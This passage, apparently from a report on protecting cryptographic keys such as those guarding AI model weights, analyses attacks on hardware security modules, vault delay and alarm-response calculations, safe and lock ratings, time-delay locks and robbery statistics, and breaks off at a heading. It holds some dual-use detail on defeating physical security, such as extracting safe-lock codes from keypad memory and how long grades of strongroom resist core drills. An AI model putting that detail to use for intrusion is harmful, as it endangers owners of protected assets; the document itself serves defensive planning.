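Maintenance visits remained a weakness in better designs. Anderson and Kuhn reported that banks accepted this risk because they kept modules under observation and closely controlled service visits. That protection fails if staff let in the wrong person. Drimer and colleagues cite fraudsters who posed as service engineers to get access to PIN terminals. In 2006, Shell withdrew its chip-card terminals from British fuel stations after a fraud involving tampering, and went back to magnetic strips for some months.

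Someone who intercepts a module during delivery has more time than a visitor and no guard to avoid. The attacker could modify the circuit board, replace the firmware or swap the whole device for a fake. A backdoor like the one Campana and Bédrune built would be particularly hard to notice because the casing would be intact, and later updates would not remove it.

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that good design and careful programming could prevent most of them. Chips can prove their identity to each other, encrypt everything they send each other, and refuse firmware without a valid signature. An attacker who adds a component to the board then sees only encrypted data. To get further, the attacker has to tamper with the chips themselves, whose features are a hundred to a million times smaller than those on the board. Sensors and inspection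 should protect the parts that encryption cannot, such as power supplies and simple switches.

This argument is convincing when the attackers are criminals but weaker when they are states. Harrison and colleagues accept that chip tampering becomes a realistic threat when the attacker is a powerful government. Their approach also depends on a working firmware check, and in the ProtectServer that check failed. A buyer can lower the risk by verifying a module's identity key on arrival and creating the root key only after that.

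### Do the best modules fail only through their software?

Anderson judges that attacks on high-end systems have exploited logical flaws, meaning errors in software or commands, rather than physical ones. The table below compares the main cases. A dash means the sources give no certificate.

| Target | Certificate | Way in | Access needed | What the attackers got | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
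| IBM 4758 with CCA, 2001 | FIPS level 4 | Commands | One permission and 10–20 minutes | The banking software's keys | New software |
| Luna CA3, 2004 | FIPS level 3 | Firmware | The security officer's authority | Private keys | None reported |
| PIN terminals, 2008 | Visa approval | Unprotected wire | Minutes with the terminal | PINs and card details, but no stored keys | Changes to bank cards |
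| Digipass 270, 2018 | – | Epoxy | Possession and a laboratory | An exposed, working chip, but no key | None reported |
| SafeNet ProtectServer, 2019 | FIPS level 3 | Firmware | Control of the server | All keys and a lasting backdoor | New firmware |
| Infineon chips, 2024 | Common Criteria, highest level | Emissions | Possession and expensive equipment | Signing keys | New firmware |
| nShield appliance, 2025 | – | Outer case | Physical access | Control of the appliance, but no keys according to Entrust | New software |

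Software attacks extracted keys from the 4758, the Luna and the ProtectServer, which supports Anderson. But only the 4758 had a level 4 enclosure. The Luna's casing was easy to open, and Bond and colleagues got the code they needed to attack a working card by opening a broken one. An owner should assume that an attacker can buy the same model and take it apart at leisure.

The Infineon case fits Anderson's judgement less well. The flaw was in software, but the attacker had to measure the chip physically, and the chip had passed the most demanding evaluation available. Anderson was writing about large modules with sensors on every side, where an attacker would first have to get a useful signal through the shielding.

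Software is probably also the weak point less often than the published cases suggest. Researchers can send a module millions of faulty commands without damaging it, but each failed attempt to cut through an enclosure may ruin an expensive sample. They would therefore publish more software attacks even if the two defences were equally weak.

The public record reveals little about what states can do, because they have good reason to keep a successful attack secret. The lack of published attacks on level 4 modules therefore doesn't show that no government has broken one. Anderson and Kuhn understood in 1996 that well-funded laboratories routinely used lasers to recover keys from chips whose layout they knew. They had also heard from a source they considered reliable that an American chipmaker had reverse engineered the US government's Clipper encryption chip shortly after its launch. Both reports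 are second-hand and concern single chips rather than sealed modules, but they suggest that the most capable attackers were ahead of the published research. An owner who fears a state should therefore not rely on the enclosure alone to protect a stolen module.

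## How long must a vault hold, and how is its resistance measured?

A vault gives guards time to arrive before an attacker can carry a module away and open it in private. Every barrier gives way eventually, so a designer compares two times. One is the time the intruders still need when the alarm goes off, and the other is the response time. The vault is strong enough if

time still needed > response time

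Any time the intruders spent before the alarm doesn't count.

Suppose a module sits in a safe inside a vault. Intruders need 2 minutes to get through the outer door, 10 for the vault door and 5 for the safe, and the guards are 12 minutes away. If a sensor fires as the intruders start on the outer door, they need 17 minutes, and the guards arrive with 5 minutes to spare. If the first alarm comes only after the vault door is open, the intruders need 5 more minutes, and the guards arrive 7 minutes too late.

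The critical detection point is the last point in an intrusion at which an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. In this example, the intruders reach it three minutes into their work on the vault door.

### From two times to a probability

The time that guards take to respond and intruders take to break in varies. In the 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a method that accounts for this variation, called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI). *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes the method as simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. The planner lists the intruders' tasks in order and gives each one an average time, a standard deviation and a chance of detection.

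Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, derives the formula. An alarm is useful only if a sensor detects the intruders and the message reaches the guards, so the probability of a successful alarm is

P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

where P(D) is the probability of detection and P(C) is the probability that the message gets through.

Let t<sub>a</sub> be the time the intruders still need at that moment, and t<sub>r</sub> the response time. Sasser assumes that both follow bell curves and that neither affects the other. The guards' margin, t<sub>a</sub> − t<sub>r</sub>, then also follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ given by

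μ = E(t<sub>a</sub>) − E(t<sub>r</sub>)

σ<sup>2</sup> = var(t<sub>a</sub>) + var(t<sub>r</sub>)

Here E is the average and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the intruders have several tasks left, the planner adds the averages of those tasks together and does the same with the variances.

The guards arrive in time if the margin is above zero. Given an alarm, the probability of that is

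P(R|A) ≈ e<sup>1.7μ/σ</sup> / (1 + e<sup>1.7μ/σ</sup>)

This approximates the area under the bell curve above zero. It gives 50% when the average margin is zero and approaches 100% as the margin grows.

With one sensor, the probability of interruption is P(I) = P(A) × P(R|A). A second sensor helps only if the first one fails, so with two sensors

P(I) = P(A<sub>1</sub>) × P(R|A<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − P(A<sub>1</sub>)) × P(A<sub>2</sub>) × P(R|A<sub>2</sub>)

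Each further sensor adds another term of the same kind.

To apply this to the vault, the planner needs standard deviations. A training exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) sets them at about 30% of each average. With the same proportion, the chances are:

| The alarm comes as the intruders start on | Time still needed | Average margin | Chance that the guards arrive in time |
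|---|---|---|---|
| The outer door | 17 minutes | +5 minutes | 85% |
| The vault door | 15 minutes | +3 minutes | 74% |
| The safe | 5 minutes | −7 minutes | 5% |

Even with five minutes to spare on average, the guards arrive too late about 15% of the time.

If the sensor on the outer door detects 90% of intruders and 95% of messages get through, the probability of interruption is 72%. Adding a second sensor of the same quality to the safe raises it only to 73%, while adding it to the vault door instead raises it to 82%.

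The formula assumes that the two alarms detect intruders and send their messages independently. If both sensors use the same telephone line, a line failure blocks both messages, and the probability falls from 82% to 79%. If the intruders cut that line before they start and nobody notices, the probability is zero, however good the sensors are.

### Faster guards, stronger doors or better sensors

Sasser works through an attack on an imaginary nuclear site with a camera outside and alarms on two doors. The guards take four minutes on average to respond, and the probability that they interrupt the intruders is only 0.35. If they arrive one minute sooner, that probability rises to about 0.87. Improving the camera's chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.8 instead raises it to 0.75. The minute matters so much because the intruders still have 3.6 minutes of work left when the outer door's alarm goes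 off, slightly less than the guards' original response time.

In Sandia's later exercise, cutting the response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises the probability from 0.54 to 0.88. Two more minutes of delay at the target bring it to 0.99. After that, adding a vibration sensor to a fence makes no visible difference, because the existing sensors already give the guards enough warning.

An owner should therefore find out which of the three is weakest before buying anything to protect a module. Thicker steel, for example, adds little protection if the first sensor is behind it, because an attacker can cut through the steel before setting off an alarm.

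EASI estimates only the probability that guards interrupt the intruders, P(I), so Sandia multiplies it by a separate probability that the guards win the confrontation. EASI also examines only one route at a time, while burglars can choose between the door, the walls and the ceiling. A newer training tool, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, searches a plan of the site for the routes with the lowest probability of interruption.

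The planner also has to decide when the attack ends. For a theft, Sandia's exercise includes the 140 seconds the thieves need to leave the site. An owner can do the same if the thieves have to carry off a whole module, but escape time gives no protection if they can copy a key on the spot and transmit it, or if they only want to destroy the keys.

The accuracy of the result also depends on the task times, which come from experiments and experts' experience. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) aims to give these times a firmer statistical basis. Sandia National Laboratories' *Risk Informed Timeline Development* (2022) adds the probability that an attack fails altogether, which EASI's task times do not account for.

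### Ratings in minutes

Most owners can't break into a vault to measure how long it resists, so they rely on ratings from laboratories that do. In the United States, the testing organisation UL publishes separate standards for safes (UL 687) and vaults (UL 608).

A UL 687 label combines letters for the means of attack with a number of minutes. TL-30 means the safe's door resisted ordinary hand and power tools for 30 minutes. TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL also adds explosives. The ending "x6" means the rating covers all six sides. Without it, the back of the safe may be much easier to break through than the front.

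UL 608 covers vault doors and the panels used for vault walls, floors and ceilings. It has four classes, based on how long the door or panel resists attack: 15 minutes for Class M, 30 minutes for Class 1, one hour for Class 2 and two hours for Class 3. Testers may use mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches in any combination. The ratings don't cover explosives or the thermal lance, a burning metal pipe fed with oxygen.

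One seller, Safe and Vault Store, describes a Class 1 vault as equivalent to a TL-30 safe. Both ratings require half an hour of resistance to attack, but only the Class 1 rating includes attacks with torches.

### Ratings in resistance units

The European standard, EN 1143-1, scores each attack in resistance units (RU). Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the 2012 edition, gives the formula

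V = (Σt × c) + ΣBV

where Σt is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient of any tool in the attack, and ΣBV is the sum of the tools' "basic values". Coefficients range from 5 RU per minute for light tools to 35 for the heaviest machinery. A high coefficient reflects noise, smoke and fumes, which make it more likely that someone will notice the burglar. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to obtain, transport and use.

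Suppose testers get through a strongroom wall after 20 minutes with an electric breaker and 4 minutes with a crowbar. The breaker has the higher coefficient, 10, and the basic values add up to 36. The score is

V = (24 × 10) + 36 = 276 RU

A strongroom needs 270 RU for grade V and 400 for grade VI, so this one reaches grade V if the testers find no easier way in.

A second team might get through in 14 minutes with tools that have a coefficient of 15 and basic values totalling 66. That attack also scores 276 RU, so a planner can't tell from the grade how many minutes the guards will have. The score also includes credit for noise, so a planner who converted it into a delay and then assumed a high chance of detection because drilling is loud would count the noise twice. The laboratory's test record is more useful for EASI because it contains the actual working times.

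For a strongroom, testers have to make a hole roughly 35 cm across, big enough for a person. A smaller hole doesn't count as entry, although a thief might be able to reach through it and pull a module off a nearby shelf. Safes have a separate minimum score for a hole about 12.5 cm across.

The explosives test is optional, and a product that passes it has the letters EX after its grade. A grade V strongroom with this mark has to provide only 14 RU of further resistance after the blast. That could be less than three minutes' work with light hand tools, so a planner who expects explosives can count on only a short delay from then on.

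BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019), the British version of the current edition, adds another optional test with a newer set of tools, marked T2. Its list of changes doesn't mention the formula. A draft of the next edition, DIN's *Secure storage units* (2026), came out in July.

### Tool time and clock time

These ratings count only working time, so an attack can take longer than its rated minutes. UL counts "net working time". Under EN 1143-1, the timekeeper generally starts the clock when a tool touches the safe or wall and stops it when contact ends. The clock doesn't run while the testers clear away rubble, move a drill stand or check their progress. For two-handed hammering, the timekeeper counts blows instead, with sixty direct blows from a light hammer making one minute, and the testers may strike no more than 250 in one attack.

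Burglars also have to carry their equipment in, set it up and rest. BSI says a real attack is likely to take considerably longer than a test, depending on the criminals, the site and the available tools.

Other test rules make the rating too generous. Only two people may work on the vault at once, and they may not run two electric tools at the same time. A larger gang could ignore both limits. But the testers study the technical drawings beforehand and may practise, which few burglars can do without inside help. An owner who fears a well-prepared team should use the rated time as the delay and not count on any extra clock time.

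Laboratories remove or disable time locks and time-delay locks before the test, so a rating gives no credit for them.

### Forced, covert and surreptitious entry

A spy who copies a key wants the owner to keep using it. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which approves security equipment for federal agencies, therefore also rates how well a door resists entry that the owner might not discover.

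*Forced* entry leaves damage that anyone using the door would notice. *Covert* entry leaves traces that a user would miss but a trained inspector could find. *Surreptitious* entry, such as working out the combination, leaves no readily detectable trace. According to GSA's *Door, Vault, Security*, a Class 5-V vault door resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours.

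A man-minute is one person working for one minute. Two people who could divide the work perfectly might therefore force a door rated at ten man-minutes in five minutes. NAVFAC EXWC, the Navy centre that runs the Defense Department's lock programme, lists the same figures in minutes and hours, which a reader could easily mistake for clock time.

Class 5-A doors, made for weapon stores, have the same forced and covert entry ratings as Class 5-V doors but no surreptitious entry rating. This makes sense because the owner can count rifles to see if any are missing, whereas a secret can be copied without anything going missing. Class 5-V is the better match for a room containing keys.

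GSA also approves Class 5 cabinets, which resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, and Class 6 cabinets, which have no forced-entry rating. A Class 6 cabinet can still show that someone has broken in, but the owner can't count on it to delay a thief who doesn't mind leaving evidence.

The main ratings compare as follows:

| Rating | Applies to | Resistance | Outside the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 687, TL-30 | Safe door | 30 minutes of tool work | Torches, explosives and the other sides |
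| UL 687, TRTL-60x6 | All six sides of a safe | 60 minutes with tools and torches | Explosives |
| UL 608, Class 3 | Vault door or panel | 2 hours with tools and torches | Thermal lances and explosives |
| EN 1143-1, grade V | Strongroom | 270 RU | Explosives, unless marked EX |
| GSA Class 5-V | Vault door | 10 man-minutes forced, 30 man-minutes covert, 20 man-hours surreptitious | The surrounding walls |

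### Alarm response in US secure facilities

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 governs the rooms where US agencies and their contractors keep their most sensitive intelligence. According to *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, which adapts the rules for AI developers, guards have to arrive within 5 minutes if the room is approved for open storage, where people may leave material on desks and shelves. They have 15 minutes if the staff lock everything in GSA-approved containers before leaving.

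The difference follows from the timing rule. In an open-storage room, an intruder who gets through the door or wall can pick up the material immediately. With closed storage, the containers add a second delay.

But guards may still arrive too late. A Class 5 cabinet resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, which two burglars might use up in 5 minutes. If the alarm sounds when they enter the room, guards who take the full 15 minutes will not arrive in time. The building's outer barriers have to provide the rest of the delay, with sensors far enough out to detect the intruders before they reach the room.

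This is the purpose of "security in depth", meaning layers around the room such as fences, guarded entrances and controlled corridors. ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, a standard issued under the directive, allows longer response times for sites inside the United States that have security in depth.

The rules for less sensitive material are looser. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, allows guards 30 minutes to reach a room that holds Secret material. If a risk assessment supports it, a site can use random checks every four hours instead of an alarm. A burglar who needs half an hour would then have only about a one-in-eight chance of being interrupted, so such checks mainly help the owner discover a forced entry afterwards.

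Discovering a theft late still helps somewhat if the thief took a signing key, which the owner can replace, but it helps much less if the thief took a weight-encryption key and already has the encrypted weights.

Many older facilities don't yet meet these rules. According to the Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 30* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence ordered all such rooms in the United States to comply with ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Owners of older vault doors, which have a black GSA label, have until October 2035 to replace them.

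### The Hatton Garden burglary

In April 2015, burglars broke into the basement vault of Hatton Garden Safe Deposit, a London company that stored valuables for jewellers. They bypassed the vault door by cutting through a concrete wall about half a metre thick with a diamond core drill.

An alarm went off on the first night of the Easter weekend. The monitoring company called the police at 00:21 on Friday, but the police gave the call a grade that meant no officers would attend. They later admitted they had not followed their normal procedures. A guard went to the building, saw nothing wrong from outside and left.

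The burglars finished the hole that night, but a cabinet of deposit boxes blocked the way and their equipment broke. They left on Friday morning, returned on Saturday night with a replacement, and emptied 73 boxes. Staff found the damage on Tuesday.

The wall and the cabinet delayed the burglars far longer than the police needed. Nearly two days passed between the alarm and the burglars' second visit. Anyone who had gone down to the basement on Friday or Saturday would have found the hole before the burglars took anything.

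A stronger wall would have made little difference. The highest strongroom grade in EN 1143-1, grade XIII, requires 4,500 RU. For the heaviest core drills, the coefficient is 35 and the basic values come to at least 315, so a strongroom that only just reached this grade could fall after

(4,500 − 315) / 35 ≈ 120 minutes

of working time. An optional core-drilling test raises the requirement to 10,000 RU, or about four and a half hours. Even with pauses, a gang could probably finish within a long weekend if nobody came to look.

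Owners can underestimate response time if they measure only until a guard arrives at the building. Here, the guard arrived within about an hour of the call but only looked through the front door and never reached the basement vault. The response time ends only when people who can stop the attack reach it. To measure that time accurately, an owner would have to run unannounced drills that end at the module.

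### Guards or automatic erasure

A module that erases its own keys doesn't need anyone to respond to an alarm. Erasure takes a fraction of a second, so even allowing for data that lingers in some memory chips, the enclosure has to delay an attacker only for seconds, while a vault with distant guards has to hold for many minutes.

A false alarm does more harm, however, if it makes a module erase its keys than if it takes up half an hour of the guards' time. If a vault has four false alarms a year and one real break-in a century, a system that erased every key at each alarm would make 400 needless erasures for each break-in. So it makes sense to let the vault's sensors call the guards and to leave erasure to the module's own sensors, which should give false alarms much less often.

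Erasure also does not help catch the intruders or stop them from tampering with other equipment in the room. An attacker who wants to shut down a developer's operations may even trigger erasure on purpose.

An owner could combine the two by letting an operator at another site check the cameras after a vault alarm and order the modules to erase their keys. If the check takes two minutes, even an alarm on the inner safe, with five minutes of work left, comes early enough to protect the keys. The guards would still be seven minutes late, but the stolen module would hold no keys. The arrangement fails if the intruders cut the connection first. The modules could be set to erase their keys whenever they lose the connection, but then an ordinary network fault would destroy the keys too. The arrangement also lets the operator erase every key at the site, so the owner needs replicas elsewhere that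 the operator can't erase.

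## What do time locks and time-delay locks add?

A vault's rating matters little if intruders can force an employee to enter the code, because the door then opens in seconds. Time locks and time-delay locks keep the door shut for a while even with the correct code, so a threatened employee cannot open it immediately.

Nobody can open a time lock outside set hours, even with the right code. Manufacturers mount the clock on the inside of the door, where burglars cannot reach it. Bank vaults usually have three clocks, any of which can release the door, so one stopped clock doesn't lock the bank out. The locks were a response to gangs that kidnapped bankers. In May 1875, a gang in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage and demanded that he open the vault. He could not, because the bank had installed a time lock a few days earlier, and the gang left without harming anyone.

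A time-delay lock accepts a code at any hour but opens only after a set wait. An owner can use a time lock at night and a delay during the day.

### One opening of a time-delay lock

Dunckel (1988), in *Holdup Delay Locks*, gives typical settings for a safe with a combination dial. With the usual delay of 15 minutes, an opening goes like this:

1. At 10:00, an employee enters the code. This starts a timer, and the bolt stays locked.
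2. The employee waits. Delays range from 4 to 30 minutes.
3. At 10:15, an opening window of two or three minutes begins. On a dial lock, the employee makes a final turn that draws back the bolt. Many electronic locks require the code again, or a second employee's code.
4. If nobody opens the safe by 10:18, it stays locked and the employee has to start again. If someone does open it, the next opening after the door closes needs a new wait.

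If the window had no closing time, staff could start the timer in the morning and leave the safe ready to open all day. Dunckel warns that anyone can get into the safe during the window if employees are inattentive. The second code guards against a stranger who could otherwise open the safe by turning a dial.

Electronic locks usually also stop accepting codes for some minutes after several wrong attempts. A thief who tries a six-digit code every five seconds would take 29 days on average to find the right one. A five-minute lockout after every fourth wrong code increases this to about 15 months. However, anyone who can reach the keypad can lock out the staff by entering wrong codes.

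Many locks keep an audit log. According to the safe maker Chubbsafes, a log may show when someone operated the lock, which codes they used and what they did. The owner may notice from it that someone used a code at an odd hour, or started the delay several times without opening the safe. However, the log can't show whether a code was entered by its assigned user or by someone else who had learned it.

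An override code opens the safe without the delay. This helps when someone needs the contents urgently, but a robber can demand the override code as easily as the ordinary one.

### What the lock standards cover

The European standard EN 1300 grades high-security locks from A to D, the highest class. European Certification Body's *Lock Guide* (2025) allows only EN 1300 locks on the safes and strongroom doors that the body certifies, and every class D lock it lists is electronic. Laboratories test how well a lock resists force, manipulation and attempts to spy out the code. But time functions are optional in the 2023 edition of EN 1300, as are alarm functions and a code for disabling the time settings. A buyer who needs a delay should therefore check that the lock has one and ask who could switch it off.

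In the United States, UL 2058 covers high-security electronic locks. UL's *Certificate of Compliance* (2024) for one Chinese manufacturer confirms that UL evaluated representative samples, and it still cites the standard's first edition.

ULSE's *Delayed-Action Timelocks* (1999), a separate standard also known as UL 887, describes two types of timing device. An automatic device can have a minimum delay of five minutes, fixed at the factory, to protect against robbery. A manual device, which the user generally sets with a key, keeps the door locked for 120 hours (five days) or more to protect against burglary. That would cover a long holiday weekend like the one the Hatton Garden burglars chose, but a time lock would not have stopped them from drilling through the wall.

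### Why a short wait can be enough

During a robbery, an employee enters the code, which starts the timer, and someone triggers an alarm. If the police need 12 minutes to arrive, a 15-minute delay satisfies the timing rule for vaults, but a five-minute delay does not.

Even so, Canadian regulators require a delay of only five minutes, because they rely mainly on deterrence. According to Abbotsford News' *Pharmacies ordered to use drug safes after surge in robberies*, the average pharmacy robbery in British Columbia took less than two minutes, and some took under 35 seconds. A five-minute delay more than triples the time a robber has to spend in the shop. It deters only robbers who know about it beforehand, so the rules also require signs.

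### Robberies before and after the safes

Dunckel argued in 1988 that delay locks can be excellent deterrents if staff use them correctly, but reported no robbery figures. The best evidence comes from British Columbia, where the pharmacists' regulator, the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, made time-delay safes compulsory on 15 September 2015. Robberies were rising at the time, with 39 in 2014 and 41 in the first eight and a half months of 2015, according to the College's *DrugSafeBC Update*.

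Andresen, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, analysed monthly police counts up to April 2017, going back to 2001 for Vancouver and 2006 elsewhere. They used a regression to estimate how much robberies changed when the rules began, allowing for trends and seasons. If the regression gives a coefficient b for the rules, then

robberies with the rules = e<sup>b</sup> × robberies expected without them

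The fall in robberies in Vancouver was probably large, but its size is uncertain. In a model that left out variables without a statistically significant effect, b was −2.829, which implies a fall of 94%, since e<sup>−2.829</sup> is 0.059. With all the variables included, the estimated fall was 83%, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30% to 96%.

Results elsewhere were weaker. In the rest of the Lower Mainland, the region around Vancouver, the reduced model showed robberies falling by about 20% a month after the rules began, but the full model showed no significant effect. The province's interior showed a similar decline, which was significant only by a lenient test. There was no detectable effect on Vancouver Island, probably because there were too few robberies.

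The study had no true control group. However, Andresen and colleagues showed that robberies of all kinds in Vancouver had been falling for years while pharmacy robberies rose, so a general decline in crime doesn't easily explain the sudden drop. Local police leaders also knew of no change in policing that could account for it. But the rules required cameras, motion sensors and warning signs as well as safes, so nobody can tell how much the safes contributed. The researchers couldn't measure burglaries, so they couldn't tell whether some thieves had switched to breaking in at night. The regulator paid for the study, and its registrar, Bob Nakagawa, was one of the five authors.

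The Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023) lists the full set of measures but gives the 94% as a figure for British Columbia, when it applies only to Vancouver.

Alberta pharmacies had until 1 July 2022 to install time-delayed safes. Ontario College of Pharmacists' *3 Ways Time-Delayed Safes Make Pharmacies and Communities Safer* reports that pharmacy robberies in Calgary fell by 80%, but it compares a full year (89 robberies in 2021) with six months (14 in the second half of 2022). Calgary had 58 robberies in the whole of 2022, according to Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023), so 44 took place in the first half of the year, and the fall from the first half to the second was 68%. Edmonton's robberies fell from 39 in 2021 to 10 in 2022, but the last of them was in April, before the deadline. Some pharmacies may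 have installed safes early, or robberies may have fallen for another reason.

Toronto's figures look most impressive over a single year. Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Time-Delayed Safes* gives a fall of 82% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024. The counts in Global News put this in context:

| Period | Pharmacy robberies in Toronto | Approximate rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 4 |
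| 2022 | 123 | 10 |
| January to early April 2023 | 60 | 19 |
| Rest of 2023 | 34 | 4 |
| January to early April 2024 | 10 | 3 |

The comparison starts at the peak of a robbery wave, and by 2024 the rate was only a little lower than in 2021, before the safes were compulsory. Most of the fall came soon after the regulator announced the rule in March 2023, a year before it reported that every pharmacy had a safe. Early installation and publicity could explain that timing, but so could the arrest of a few busy gangs.

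The American pharmacy chain CVS Health reports that robberies at its Indianapolis stores fell by 70% after it installed time-delay safes in 2015. It chose the city because robberies there were high, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. Fox Business' *CVS completes rollout of time-delay drug safes at 851 Texas pharmacy locations* reports a 50% fall across 19 states and Washington, DC. A CVS executive quoted by TribLive credited the safes combined with the stores' other security measures.

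These figures suggest that delay safes, combined with signs and cameras, probably deter many robbers. They are weaker evidence about someone who wants a particular key. Police told Andresen and colleagues that the pharmacy robbers were often low-level drug dealers, who could look for drugs elsewhere. A spy who needs one developer's root key cannot switch to an easier target.

### Robbers who wait, cut or know the override

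A robber willing to wait can hold the staff until the timer runs out. If nobody has raised an alarm, the delay only prolongs the danger. A Mississauga pharmacist who had been robbed told insauga that a wait of five to ten minutes can put staff at greater risk (*New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone*). A delay lock therefore needs an alarm that staff can trigger unnoticed, such as a duress code.

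A robber can also arrive when the wait is nearly over. If staff open a safe eight times in a ten-hour day and each window lasts three minutes, the safe is ready to open for 24 minutes, or 4% of the day. A robber who arrives at random will probably miss these windows, but watching the routine beforehand makes it possible to arrive in time for one. Dunckel recommends keeping the safe out of public view and not revealing how long the delay is. The other remedy is to use two safes, one for everyday access and a hidden one with a delay for the rest.

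None of this affects a thief who cuts the safe open or carries it away. Ontario requires the safe to be solid metal and either fixed in place or too heavy to remove easily.

A delay that one person can override doesn't protect against threats, because a robber only has to find and threaten that person. Ontario bans override codes, keys and any other way around the delay. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* says nobody can override the delay on the company's safes.

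But the owner may not know about every override. 404 Media's *Massively Popular Safe Locks Have Secret Backdoor Codes* reports that US Senator Ron Wyden, in a letter, accused two of the biggest makers of commercial safe locks of building in reset codes that could let outsiders open a safe without the owner's consent. Customers did not always know about these codes. Wyden's office found that the Defense Department bans such locks for sensitive and classified government use, partly because of the codes, but had not warned the public.

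Banning overrides is a problem when somebody needs the contents quickly. The problem is small for pharmacies, since other provinces told Ontario's regulator that the safes had no significant effect on patients' waiting times. It can be more serious for a walk-in vault with a time lock, because someone shut inside may have to wait until morning. Some vaults have emergency ventilators for that reason.

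### Codes stored on the wrong side of the door

In August 2025, security researchers Omo and Rowley showed that they could open widely used electronic safe locks in seconds (*Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, 2025). The locks are made by SecuRam, which supplies Liberty Safe and other brands, and major retail chains use them in commercial safes. The researchers became interested when Liberty gave the authorities a customer's code and they wondered how it was able to do so.

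They found that the locks stored their codes in the keypad on the outside of the door. SecuRam had encrypted the codes, but Grunwald explains in *Safe locks from SecuRam* that the encryption key was in the keypad too. Anyone who could read the keypad's memory could recover the codes, including the master code. A thief with an ordinary code would still have to wait out any delay. A master code may be worse, because on many locks it also controls the settings.

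UL had certified these locks as high-security, and the researchers blame outdated standards. Certified locks had been defeated before. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2016) describes how a hacker known as Plore worked out the codes of UL-certified locks through side channels, using power consumption in one case and timing in another.

SecuRam's lawyers put pressure on Omo and Rowley, according to the notes for the pair's Embedded.fm podcast episode, *The Password Is All Zeros*. Legal pressure doesn't make safes already in use more secure. An owner who relies on an electronic lock should find out where it stores its codes and keep strangers away from the keypad. A sound design would use the keypad only to pass on digits, and would check the code and run the timer inside the safe.

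### A delay that others can cancel

A security module, or a service that approves requests to it, can impose a similar wait. It records a request to use a key, notifies several people, and carries out the request only if nobody cancels it within a set time D. The people notified can be in other cities, so an attacker who threatens one employee cannot easily silence the rest. They don't have to travel to cancel the request, so D only has to be long enough for one of them to read the notice, recognise that something is wrong and cancel.

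This would help against the hijacked administrator account described earlier. If changes to the access policy took effect only after a day, the attack would depend on nobody questioning the notice during that time.

The wait also holds up honest requests, and a simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose there are f fraudulent requests a year, each of which would cause a loss L, and it takes m hours on average for someone to notice and cancel one. There are also u urgent honest requests a year, and each hour of waiting costs h. If the time to notice follows an exponential distribution, the yearly value of a delay of D hours is

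V = f × L × (1 − e<sup>−D/m</sup>) − u × h × D

The table uses invented figures: one fraudulent request in 50 years, a loss of $100 million, six hours to notice, two urgent requests a year, and a cost of $50,000 an hour.

| Delay | Fraudulent requests cancelled | Losses avoided per year | Cost of waiting per year | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% | $0.31 million | $0.1 million | $0.21 million |
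| 4 hours | 49% | $0.97 million | $0.4 million | $0.57 million |
| 8 hours | 74% | $1.47 million | $0.8 million | $0.67 million |
| 12 hours | 86% | $1.73 million | $1.2 million | $0.53 million |
| 24 hours | 98% | $1.96 million | $2.4 million | −$0.44 million |

On these figures, the best delay is about seven hours, and a full-day delay is worse than no delay. If a person on duty cut the average time to notice from six hours to one, the best delay would fall to three hours and its net value would rise to $1.6 million. Paying someone to watch for notices may therefore achieve more than lengthening the delay.

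The owner can avoid much of the disruption by delaying only some operations. Exporting a root key, approving a new program to load the weights and adding an administrator are rare, and an owner can usually plan them. Loading weights onto a server that has restarted is routine, and a wait there would turn a brief power cut into a long outage. A service could release keys immediately to servers and software already on an approved list, and delay only changes to the list. However, an attacker who takes over an approved server could then get keys without waiting.

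Time delays can cause problems in emergencies. If a developer has to sign a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a day's delay gives them another day to do damage. If every module at a site has erased its keys, the same delay holds up recovery from a backup. Disabling a stolen credential should take effect immediately because it only removes access, but an intruder with an administrator's account could use the same command to shut down the company's systems. An emergency route that skips the delay is an override, so no single person should be able to use it. Requiring approval from several people in different places would take longer, but probably still much less than a day.

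The power to cancel can also be abused. A corrupt employee could block every request, including one to replace a key they had stolen. The owner can record who cancels what and let a larger group overrule repeated cancellations.

An attacker may also try to block the notices. If requests go through unless someone objects, cutting the network connection is enough to get one approved. The module could start the timer only after the recipients' systems confirm delivery, but then a network fault would delay legitimate requests.

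The module has to measure the delay with its own clock, because an intruder who controls the server it is plugged into could set that server's clock forward and skip the wait. Every route to the key, including backups, needs the same delay. A delay on requests does not stop an attacker who can open the enclosure and read the key directly from memory.

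## How can a system detect or withstand coercion of the people who hold access?

A time-delay lock gives the police time to arrive, but only if someone has called them. An employee under threat can alert them with a duress signal, a covert alarm given while appearing to obey the attacker, but this requires a frightened person to take a risk. The owner can also divide access so that no employee can comply alone, which doesn't depend on anyone taking that risk but slows down legitimate work.

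### Violence against cryptocurrency holders

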